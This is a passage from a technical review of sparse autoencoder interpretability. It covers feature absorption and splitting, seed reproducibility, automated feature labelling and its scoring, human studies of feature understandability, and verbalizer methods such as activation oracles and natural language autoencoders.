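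To measure how common absorption was, the team counted words that the probe classified correctly while all the main entries for the letter were inactive. They called a case absorption if one other entry pointed partly along the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where the main entry is weakly active or where several entries together take its place. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point attention has moved the information about the letter to another position.

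The sparsity setting also changed what the entries detected. In SAEs with few active entries, the first-letter entries were usually right when active but missed many words. SAEs with many active entries caught more of the right words but also responded to many wrong ones. The best average scores, which can only be calculated with labels, came at around 25 to 50 active entries in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The results varied by letter, so Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as ideal settings.

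Absorption may also explain why Peng and colleagues' feature for words starting with "a" lost most of its "ab" words under a strict limit on active entries.

### Designs that reduce absorption

Training on more text does not reliably reduce absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens and found that those trained on less data often had less absorption. Changes to the training objective are more promising.

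A Matryoshka SAE rebuilds each activation several times, first with a small part of its dictionary and then with larger and larger parts. Suppose the smallest part contains "starts with S" but not "snake". If the "starts with S" entry is active on "snake", the small dictionary rebuilds the activation (1, 1) as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. If the entry is inactive, the error is 2. Leaving "snake" out of the broad entry therefore increases the error, so broad entries tend to stay active on all the cases they describe.

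In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose comparing strengths across many inputs. For ten S-words, one of which is "snake", the strengths add up to 11 with separate entries for S-words and for "snake", and to 10.41 after absorption, so the usual penalty favours absorption. Their method instead treats each entry's ten strengths as a vector and adds up the vectors' lengths. This gives √10 + 1 = 4.16 for separate entries and √9 + √2 = 4.41 after absorption, so the new penalty favours separate entries. The method applies this penalty only to entries with similar directions, because otherwise it would push unrelated features together. The proof that it discourages absorption requires a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs the team examined.

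The team compared several designs on Gemma 2 2B, using 65,536 entries and five random seeds for each. The baseline was BatchTopK, a version of top-k that lets the number of active entries vary between activations. OrtSAE, another repair, discourages entries from having similar directions.

| Design | Absorption | Overlap between entries | Output preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 0.33 | 0.9621 |
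| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 0.10 | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 6.6% | 0.10 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 0.19 | 0.9597 |

Overlap is the average cosine similarity between each entry and its nearest neighbour. It is a rough sign of composition, since entries for "red triangle" and "red square" would both point partly towards "red". The last column measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when the rebuilt activations replace the originals, with a maximum of 1. Matryoshka removed about four fifths of the measured absorption but reduced accuracy slightly, while C2R removed about two thirds without reducing accuracy. Splitting hardly changed because there was little to remove, with an average of 1.10 entries per letter for BatchTopK and 1.04 for C2R.

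*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. A narrow entry can have a broader "parent", and it can then be active only when the parent is. For example, if "starts with S" is the parent of "snake", the "snake" entry can't be active while "starts with S" is off. On GPT-2, this design did about as well as Matryoshka on absorption and splitting and rebuilt activations more accurately, but more of its entries were never active.

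Cao and colleagues also found that entries being active together is poor evidence of a hierarchy. One entry responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Another responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", and whenever it was active, the time entry was weakly active too. A test based only on which entries are active together would wrongly classify party names as a kind of time. The team therefore also required the parent's direction to help rebuild the narrower concept. Their tree produced substantially more pairs that passed both tests than other SAEs did, though some of its pairs still failed.

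### When one direction per feature is too few

All these repairs except the tree's links treat each entry as an independent direction, which suits features that lie along a line. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) proved that features with more dimensions must split across several entries if the sparsity limit is too tight. Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle, but the SAE may use only one entry at a time to rebuild it. Each entry covers one line through the centre, so positions between the lines are rebuilt with some error. Keeping that error below 10% of the circle's radius takes 16 evenly spaced lines, and keeping it below 5% takes 32. If the SAE could use two entries at once, two directions at right angles would be enough to rebuild every position exactly.

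More generally, let the feature have $d$ dimensions and let the SAE use at most $k$ entries for it, with $k$ smaller than $d$. If the activation has length $t$ and the largest permitted error is $\varepsilon$, the number of entries $N$ must satisfy

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on the error. For the circle, $d = 2$ and $k = 1$, so the exponent is 1 and halving the error doubles the minimum. For a four-dimensional feature with one active entry, the exponent is 3, and halving the error multiplies the minimum by eight.

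The proof assumes that the feature's values fill a continuous patch of directions. If a model represents the days of the week as seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues found, seven dictionary entries can cover them exactly. The dictionary would still split the feature into pieces, but the number of pieces would not grow without limit.

An L1 penalty can encourage splitting even when enough entries are allowed to be active. With entries along (1, 0) and (0, 1), rebuilding the point (1, 1) takes a total strength of 2. An extra entry along the diagonal reduces that to 1.41, although the first two can already represent everything it does. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof of this preference does not cover top-k SAEs.

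The sparsity setting can sharply change how many dictionary entries are needed to reconstruct a feature. In a simulation, Dalili and Mahdavi counted the entries that accounted for 90% of a known feature's reconstruction. When they lowered the number of active entries from 64 to 32, the count rose from about 32 to 647 for a 16-dimensional feature but stayed near 8 for a four-dimensional one.

Their alternative replaces single directions with small groups and limits the number of active groups. A group can use all its directions at once, so a whole circle can fit inside it. On GPT-2, they compared 4,096 groups of six directions with ordinary dictionaries that had the same total number of directions:

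- Absorption in the first-letter test fell to 8.7%, from 21.4% for the best of three ordinary designs. That was BatchTopK, so the large advantage that Matryoshka showed on Gemma 2 did not appear here.
- The groups were better at showing which member of a family a text mentioned, such as which weekday. Classifiers using one group were right 86.2% of the time, while those using up to six ordinary entries reached at most 68.9%.
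- The groups preserved slightly less of the model's performance, 98.7% compared with 99.6% or more. Written descriptions also predicted their activity less well, scoring 83.2% compared with 86.3% to 88.4%.

The model also uses at least some of these groups. In Mistral 7B, removing the month group's directions from an activation lowered the probability of a month's name from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing control groups left it above 84%.

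Even a feature that lies in a simple region of activation space may not match a single dictionary entry. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary ReLU entry is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it cannot isolate a cluster surrounded by other clusters. Several entries can sometimes isolate the cluster together, so that only its members activate all of them. This fails if points outside the concept lie between its members, so Zhang and colleagues say that splitting a concept across several entries is not a general solution for hierarchies.

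Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of examples. By that definition, every dictionary entry has its own concept, and an entry looks like a jumble only when compared with the concepts people already have. An entry that looks meaningless could therefore be a real idea without a name, or it could be a fragment that another training run would divide differently.

### The same data with different seeds

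Training an SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If a dictionary lists the model's real features, changing the seed should not change the list much. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs from different seeds on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M. Each SAE had about 32,000 entries, and they trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

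Paulo and Belrose paired the entries to maximize their average similarity, once using the encoders' directions and once using the decoders'. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. 42% of entries were shared. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of a dictionary's entries had no match in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their entries.

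Agreement between dictionaries was lower when they were larger and higher when they were trained for longer. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than the newer top-k SAEs.

Many unmatched entries still made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. Its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that people should not treat it as a complete list of the model's features.

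Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which dictionary entries reappear across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs on a layer of GPT-2, with about 16,000 entries each. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than 42%, but they used a different model and layer, trained dictionaries half the size, and matched entries by their decoders alone.

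The average combines two different groups of entries. Most were stable and reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller, unstable group reappeared in almost none. Removing the stable entries damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries more often tracked fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable entries.

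Together, the unstable entries from one run spanned nearly the same region of activation space as those from another, so they were not simply noise. This region had fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable entries spanned. The SAEs seem to have learned the same region but with different axes, like the rotated concepts in the bird example. For such entries, the region is reproducible, but any single direction in it depends partly on the seed.

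To select for stability, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled entries from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and used them to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it rebuilt activations almost as well as an ordinary one. However, unstable entries were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so this filter may discard rare concepts along with the fragments, a drawback for someone looking for unfamiliar ideas.

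Martin-Linares and Ling selected dictionary entries for usefulness as well as persistence. Over seven rounds of training on Gemma 2 2B, they carried forward the entries that contributed most to the model's predictions. This left 197 entries from a dictionary of about 65,000. They copied and froze the encoder directions between rounds, so the result shows that these directions stayed useful, but not that a fresh search would find them again.

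An SAE can score well on ordinary benchmarks even when few of its features reappear in another SAE. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well, but only 2% of its features passed a strict matching test. With 50 million tokens, 29% passed. Stopping training when the reconstruction error levelled off would therefore have been much too early to get reproducible features.

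### Random networks and dictionaries of dictionaries

A feature can appear in every run without reflecting anything the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs trained on transformers with random weights produced entries with plausible automatic descriptions. This can happen because a random network still turns different words into different activations, so an entry can track the word "the" even though the network has learned nothing about English.

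A convincing description is therefore not enough to show that a feature is a real unit. Researchers can train another SAE on a randomly initialised copy of the model and compare the results. McGrath and colleagues made a similar comparison using probes on AlphaZero. If the random copy yields an equally good feature, the pattern may come from the input alone.

Another test breaks dictionary entries into smaller parts. Bart Bussmann and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE", which treats the directions in one dictionary as activations and rebuilds them from a second dictionary. Chanin and colleagues report that it could break an "Einstein" entry into pieces such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". One would expect the last piece if the "Einstein" entry had absorbed a first-letter feature.

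According to Martin-Linares and Ling, many dictionary entries are close to sparse mixtures of "meta-latents", the features learned by a meta-SAE, so the entries are not the smallest units. But a meta-SAE is also an SAE and can itself split or absorb features. Meta-latents are therefore also candidate units, and researchers need separate evidence that the model uses them.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

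Simpler methods often do at least as well as SAEs on known concepts. They did so on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, and Martin-Linares and Ling report the same for SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs.

Absorption offers a partial explanation. A probe for "starts with S" learns from labelled examples that include "short", while the matching dictionary entry may not activate on that word. A detector based on that entry would then miss "short" every time, however well the SAE reconstructed the activation.

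In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) blame another restriction, which is that most SAEs allow only positive strengths. A contrast such as male and female therefore needs two entries, one for each end. A simple alternative called difference-in-means can represent both ends with one direction, which it finds by subtracting the average activation of examples without a concept from the average of examples with it.

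Zhu and colleagues changed the sparsity rule to keep the strengths with the largest absolute values. With two active entries, strengths of 3, −2.5 and 1 become 3, −2.5 and 0, whereas ordinary top-k would keep 3 and 1. One resulting entry was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Across four language models and seven detection and steering tasks, the new SAEs performed about as well as difference-in-means, and sometimes better. The earlier gap may therefore have come partly from the design of the SAEs tested then.

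These comparisons matter even to someone who uses SAEs only to discover concepts, because they show that an entry's apparent meaning is a poor guide to which inputs activate it.

### Before anyone studies a candidate

Suppose an SAE trained on a chess network has an entry that is active in certain quiet positions, and no grandmaster recognises what those positions have in common. Learning the idea could take a person many hours, so it makes sense to check first that the entry didn't result from a fault in the search.

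The researcher should retrain the SAE with other seeds, dictionary sizes and sparsity settings. If the entry keeps reappearing, it is a good candidate for a real unit. If only the surrounding region reappears, and not the entry itself, the lesson should cover the region, because choosing one direction from it would be arbitrary. The researcher should also look for a matching entry in a chess network with random weights. Finding one would suggest that the pattern comes from how the positions are encoded.

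Gaps are harder to find without labels, but the researcher can look for the mismatch in the snake example. The activation for "snake" points as far along the "starts with S" direction as the activations for other S-words do, yet the entry is inactive. The researcher can collect chess positions with the same mismatch and check which other entries are active in them. Overlapping features can also cause this mismatch, so these positions are only possible gaps. If a Matryoshka SAE finds a similar entry without the exceptions, the strange boundary probably came from the first SAE, and students should not have to learn it.

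The researcher should then check whether a simple combination of known chess concepts predicts the feature's strength. A new combination may still be worth teaching, but it needs a different lesson than a wholly new idea would. Finally, the researcher should test the effects of removing and strengthening the feature in positions not used in the search, with changes of the same size in random directions as controls. If the network's moves and evaluations change no more than they do with the controls, a player has little reason to study the feature.

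## Naming features and checking the names

A feature that passes these checks still needs a description before people can discuss it. A chess player could spend hours describing one feature, but a large dictionary can hold a million. Researchers therefore use language models to write most of the descriptions, or labels, and usually to check them too.

### How a feature gets a label

The usual procedure comes from OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 and to score the descriptions. Most descriptions scored poorly, and only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had one that reached 0.8 out of 1, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025).

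Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the procedure to SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed a second language model 40 short excerpts with the active tokens marked, and asked what the excerpts had in common. For excerpts containing phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", its answer included "prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". To test the label, they had a scoring model use it to distinguish new excerpts that activate the feature from ones that do not. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200, and one of the main scoring tests would cost nearly $6,000.

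The choice of excerpts matters a great deal. Suppose a feature tracks statements of what somebody must do. It is most active on contracts and statutes, so a labeller that sees only the strongest examples writes "legal text". The scoring model then looks for legal text in new excerpts:

| New excerpts | Legal texts among them | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with strong activation, such as leases | 10 | 10 |
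| 10 with medium activation, such as staff handbooks | 5 | 5 |
| 10 with weak activation, such as the rules of board games | 1 | 1 |
| 30 with no activation | 1 | 29 |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the scoring model's accuracy on active excerpts and its accuracy on inactive ones. If the test uses only strong activations and inactive excerpts, the label scores (10/10 + 29/30)/2 = 0.98. It scores 0.53 with weak activations instead of strong ones, hardly better than guessing, and 0.75 with all three levels.

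Paulo and colleagues found this pattern in real features. Labels written from the strongest examples were concise and specific but missed many weaker activations. Labels written from examples across the whole range of activation strengths did better on average, though some were too broad to be useful.

### What the scores measure

The test in the table is detection. The scoring model predicts only whether an excerpt activates the feature, so a label can pass without identifying the words that activate it. Simulation is stricter because the scoring model must predict the feature's strength at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

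A feature might have actual strengths of 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0 on the five words of "The tenant shall pay rent". Given the label "legal text", a scoring model might predict 0, 6, 3, 3 and 3, which has a correlation of 0 with the actual strengths. Given "words that impose an obligation", it might predict 0, 0, 9, 1 and 0, for a correlation of 0.99.

Paulo and colleagues compared several scores with the judgments of people, who rated how well 81 labels fitted excerpts:

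| Score | What it tests | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Can a model tell whether the right tokens are marked? | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Can a model predict the strength at each token? | 0.60 |
| Detection | Can a model tell which excerpts activate the feature? | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Does the label make active excerpts easier to predict? | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Is the label's vector similar to those of active excerpts? | 0.32 |

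All five scores concern the inputs that activate a feature, and some features are easier to describe by their effects. One feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words to do with reputation, but the inputs that activated it had no simple description. Paulo and colleagues therefore added an intervention score, which compares text that the model writes with and without steering:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{steered text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{ordinary text})\right]$$

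If a scoring model gives the label "reputation" a probability of 0.02 after reading steered text and 0.005 after ordinary text, the intervention score is log(0.02/0.005), or about 1.4. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a different kind of label may be enough to explain some features that seem meaningless.

A label that accurately describes the inputs that activate a feature can still be wrong about the feature's effects. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons on both inputs and effects. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal influence on the concepts the labels named.

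### Scores that ignore the label

A label such as "legal text" may describe something that merely accompanies what activates the feature. Random excerpts in which the feature is inactive seldom expose this error, because few of them are legal texts. Newer tests use harder cases. *From Input to Output* (2026) has a language model write prompts that are close in meaning to the label but should not activate the feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses excerpts in which a different feature with a similar direction is active. It also uses separate articles for writing and testing labels, and has two language models test each other's labels.

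Even a label that passes may describe nothing the network learned, because features from random networks can also get plausible labels. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in many settings, features from random networks got fuzzing scores similar to those from trained language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The scores fell to about chance only when each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, but the fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference. The problem may be smaller outside language, since a study of chess games cited in the paper found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

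The way software builds a test can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. The software had marked an average of 1.9 tokens in active excerpts and 3.6 in inactive ones. Given the number of marks on inactive excerpts, a rule that only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.84 for language models that read the labels and excerpts.

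Chen did not find that the language models relied on this clue, and removing it left one model's scores about the same. The labels also carry some information, since in simulation tests on excerpts cut at random points, predictions from the real labels had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true strengths, compared with 0.01 for labels shuffled between features. But researchers can learn little from a fuzzing score of 0.84 without knowing what a rule that ignores the label would score, just as they can learn little from a probe's score without Garg's floor.

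Scores are particularly unreliable for choosing individual features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the excerpts, the random sample, the labelling model and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices explained more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but for three of the four scores tested, the ten best features in two random samples overlapped about as much as they would by chance. Fuzzing, which had agreed best with human ratings, changed even when the team only paraphrased the label. Detection was the most stable score, though it still varied with the sample.

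### What experts found in 16,384 features

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for finding out why a label fails and gave it to three interpretability researchers. The study used an SAE with 16,384 features on Gemma 2 9B. Three language models had each labelled every feature, and the tool showed the researchers the labels, three scores for each label and a range of excerpts on which the feature was active. Each researcher made final diagnoses of between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended that researcher's judgments to the rest.

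| Diagnosis | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels describe the feature well | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Active excerpts have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Labels miss a pattern in spelling or form | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Labels miss a topic, tone or other context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

The counts are rough. Kim and colleagues checked the diagnoses against a reference set that one of the team had labelled with help from a language model. The experts' diagnoses had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65, averaged over the categories, but the classifier's had only 0.23 to 0.29. The most credible finding, on which all three experts agreed, is that incoherent features are far more common than bad labels for coherent ones.

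Automatic scores mostly failed to detect incoherent features. When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with cut-offs based mainly on the scores, the cut-offs identified 10% of the incoherent features in the reference set, compared with 67% to 87% for the experts. The cut-offs passed 58% of the incoherent features as well explained.

Scoring features one at a time also can't reveal an arbitrary division between two of them. One feature responded to words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Both labels were accurate, and an expert noticed the absorption only by reading the two features' excerpts side by side.

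The labels could also influence the experts. One expert, who read the labels before the excerpts, rejected the label "missing" for a feature after finding few matches, then accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues attribute this reversal and two others to anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first suggestion. The two experts who studied the excerpts first made no reversals. This evidence is weak, but reading the excerpts first takes no extra effort.

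A diagnosis of "no coherent pattern" depends on which patterns an expert can recognise. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the category may include features with several meanings and features best described by their effects. It would also include any useful concept that no expert has.

### Studies with human participants

Feldhus and Kopf found that most automatic scores measure correlation, and they called for more tests of whether a label predicts a feature's effects. They also found that researchers in this field ask people to judge labels less often than researchers in related areas of language research do. They suggest this is because it is difficult and expensive to say what an ambiguous feature does, and because the field has mostly produced explanations for experts.

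The largest recent study with human participants, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), compared six vision models. Two were supervised, meaning they had learned to sort images into categories chosen by people, and four were foundation models, trained on broad data for many uses. For each feature, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it, maps of where it was active in those images, and an artificial image designed to activate it. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

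| Model | Type | Click score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | foundation | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | foundation | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | foundation | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | foundation | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The features of all four foundation models were harder to understand than those of ViT-B, the supervised model of similar size. Models that were better at classifying images, dividing them into regions or grouping the parts of an object did not have features that were easier to understand. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated. But with only six models, the study could have detected only a very strong correlation. The estimated correlations for classifying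 images and dividing them into regions were all negative, so more capable models might be somewhat harder to understand.

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features that are useful but hard for people to grasp, which would fit Olah's guess about very capable models. Their data also support the simpler explanation that a feature spread over half a picture is hard to point to, even if the idea behind it is familiar. The models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas were the easiest to understand, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between how localized the features were and the click score. The supervised models had also learned from human categories, which may have given them an advantage.

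People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although these had the lowest click score and the least agreement between descriptions. How well people think they understand a feature is therefore a poor substitute for a test. In a user study for *FaCT* (2025), participants rated the interpretability of visual concepts on a five-point scale. Showing them which parts of the image had contributed to a concept raised ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point. The ratings alone can't show whether participants understood the concepts better or only felt that they did.

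Test design also affects results when people take the test. Earlier studies showed participants examples of a feature and asked which of two new images would activate it. Colin and colleagues repeated this with examples that gave almost no information about the feature. Participants still chose correctly 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another, apparently by process of elimination. Correcting for this reversed the two models' ranking.

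### Who supplies the categories?

In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) object that researchers impose their own categories on a model and then mistake them for discoveries about it, which the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls an inscription error. Their main example is the graph for the Dallas prompt, in which Lindsey and colleagues grouped features by hand into "supernodes" with names such as "Texas".

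The grouping depends heavily on intuition. According to the forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, researchers inspect the features, group those that seem to play similar roles into supernodes, and revise the groups by trial and error, which takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* had a language model do the grouping, and its supernodes scored as well as those made by people. On prompts like the Dallas one, the model found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 cases. This saves labour but does not answer the objection, because the language model learned its categories from human writing.

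Choosing a category does not guarantee that it will pass a test. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" supernode with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", but it could have answered "Austin" again or produced nonsense. If they had mistakenly included features for cattle in the "Texas" group, suppressing the group would also have disrupted the model's answers about ranches in Argentina, an effect we would not expect from the label. Other researchers can run such tests with *circuit-tracer*, a free tool for setting features to chosen values, and Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes a way to steer whole supernodes on the Neuronpedia website.

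Interventions can show that a grouping is wrong, but they can't show that a successful grouping is the only possible one. "Texas" and "the state that the city is in" predict the same result for the Dallas prompt. Parts of a supernode may also have different effects that cancel out when researchers change them together. Researchers can test the parts separately and try prompts for which rival labels predict different results.

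The two sides are closer than they seem. Pafla and colleagues want explanations that let people act with predictable results. Their example is a clinic's scoring rule in which a raised blood test result always adds one point. A supernode with tested effects gives a researcher something similar, although it is of little use to someone just chatting with the model.

### The pull of existing words

A bad grouping of familiar ideas will often fail a test. An unfamiliar idea can cause a harder problem, because the nearest familiar label may pass the test even though it doesn't match the idea exactly.

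Suppose a chess network has a feature for a new concept, and the king is exposed in 80 of 100 positions that activate the feature and 10 of 100 that don't. A labeller that has no word for the new concept will probably write "exposed king". That label's balanced accuracy is (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85, which looks good. But the new concept differs from an exposed king only in the 30 positions where the feature and the label disagree, and the usual procedure treats those as errors.

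The instructions to the labeller can make its labels less accurate. Paulo and colleagues asked for a concise description of what the examples had in common and told the labeller that it need not mention uninformative examples. An example that doesn't fit the obvious label can easily look uninformative, so the labeller may leave it out. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that labels also reflect the weaknesses of the model that writes them, such as poor counting and spatial reasoning. For example, a labeller that can't count might label a feature for groups of three birds as "birds".

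People reuse familiar labels too. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed labels that experts had written for 722 features in two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels and gave 101 features the label "plural nouns". Some of this repetition is harmless, since a model may represent the same property in several layers. But the experts' notes also record differences that the label omits: some "plural nouns" features were active in algebra or scientific writing, and others predicted words such as "are" and "were". McCann expects automatic labels to be even more repetitive, but did not test this.

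McCann proposes a score that would detect such labels. It compares a feature with its neighbours, which are other features active on similar inputs. For each pair, the scoring model is given one text that activates only the feature and one that activates only the neighbour, and has to use the feature's label to pick the text that activates the feature. In the chess example, the neighbour could be a feature for exposed kings. The label "exposed king" would then lead the scoring model to pick the wrong position almost every time, even though the label's balanced accuracy is 0.85.

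A poor result on this test could mean that the feature is a new concept or that the mismatches are noise. The researcher should check whether similar mismatches turn up in new positions and whether the feature affects the network's moves there as it does elsewhere. If both are true, a number and a set of examples would be a better provisional name than a familiar phrase.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that when people's judgments or scores don't distinguish a trained network's explanations from a random network's, the explanations may be equivalent, or the measures may be unable to describe the machine's concepts. A feature label that fails a check is ambiguous in the same way.

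In *Glyph* (2026), a system for finding concepts in clinical data, an automatic labeller that relied on radiology reports could broadly interpret 52.5% of the concepts from a medical imaging model. Radiologists then looked at scans for some of the remaining concepts and found that many had a recognisable meaning. One concept was active in patients whose bowels were severely swollen and full of fluid. The radiologists already knew this condition, but they could identify the concept only by looking at the images.

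## Translating activations into prose

A feature's label sums up what many inputs have in common. A researcher may have to piece together dozens of these labels to find out what a model was representing at one moment. A verbalizer is a language model trained to describe a single activation in ordinary language. It can combine words freely, so its descriptions aren't limited to the entries in a dictionary of features. However, they can be fluent even when they are false.

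### Questions with known answers

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to study. Each question contains placeholders, where the researchers add the activation under study, $v$, to the oracle's own activation, $h$:

$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The scaling gives both parts the same length, so the oracle can take in activations of any size.

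Training the oracle requires questions whose answers the researchers already know. Some came from conversations where a hidden instruction told the model to talk like a pirate, for example, so the researchers knew what its tone should be. Others came from standard classification tasks, such as whether a review is positive. In the largest group, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the text that produced the activations.

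The oracles also had some success on tasks unlike those they were trained on. One test used models that had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the models. But the oracles were often wrong, and their answers did not indicate uncertainty.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by about 10%. A question can also suggest its own answer, so an oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian may guess "yes" because of the wording. Somebody also has to think of the question, which is a serious limitation when looking for ideas that nobody has had.

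### Rebuilding an activation from its description

The same paper, which Anthropic published in May 2026, introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that needs no questions. It consists of a verbalizer, which writes a description of an activation, and a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. An NLA represents the activation as a few short paragraphs of English instead of an SAE's list of feature strengths.

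Both parts start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt with the activation inserted in place of one token. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, followed by a learned linear map. Training reduces the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\right]$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's description and $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The fraction of variance explained compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation, $\bar{h}$:

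$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \bar{h}\|^2\right]}$$

The team scales every activation to length 1. If the reconstruction also has length 1, the squared error is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. A cosine of 0.9 gives an error of 0.2. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.8, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

Untrained copies produce nonsense because they have never been given an activation in place of a word, so the team began with a supervised warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote short summaries of what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the snippet's last activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This typically brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Claude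 saw only the text, so the verbalizer was at first learning Claude's guesses about what an activation contains.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each. If one description leads to an error of 0.5 and another to an error of 0.3, training makes descriptions like the second more likely. The reconstructor also keeps learning from the new descriptions. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

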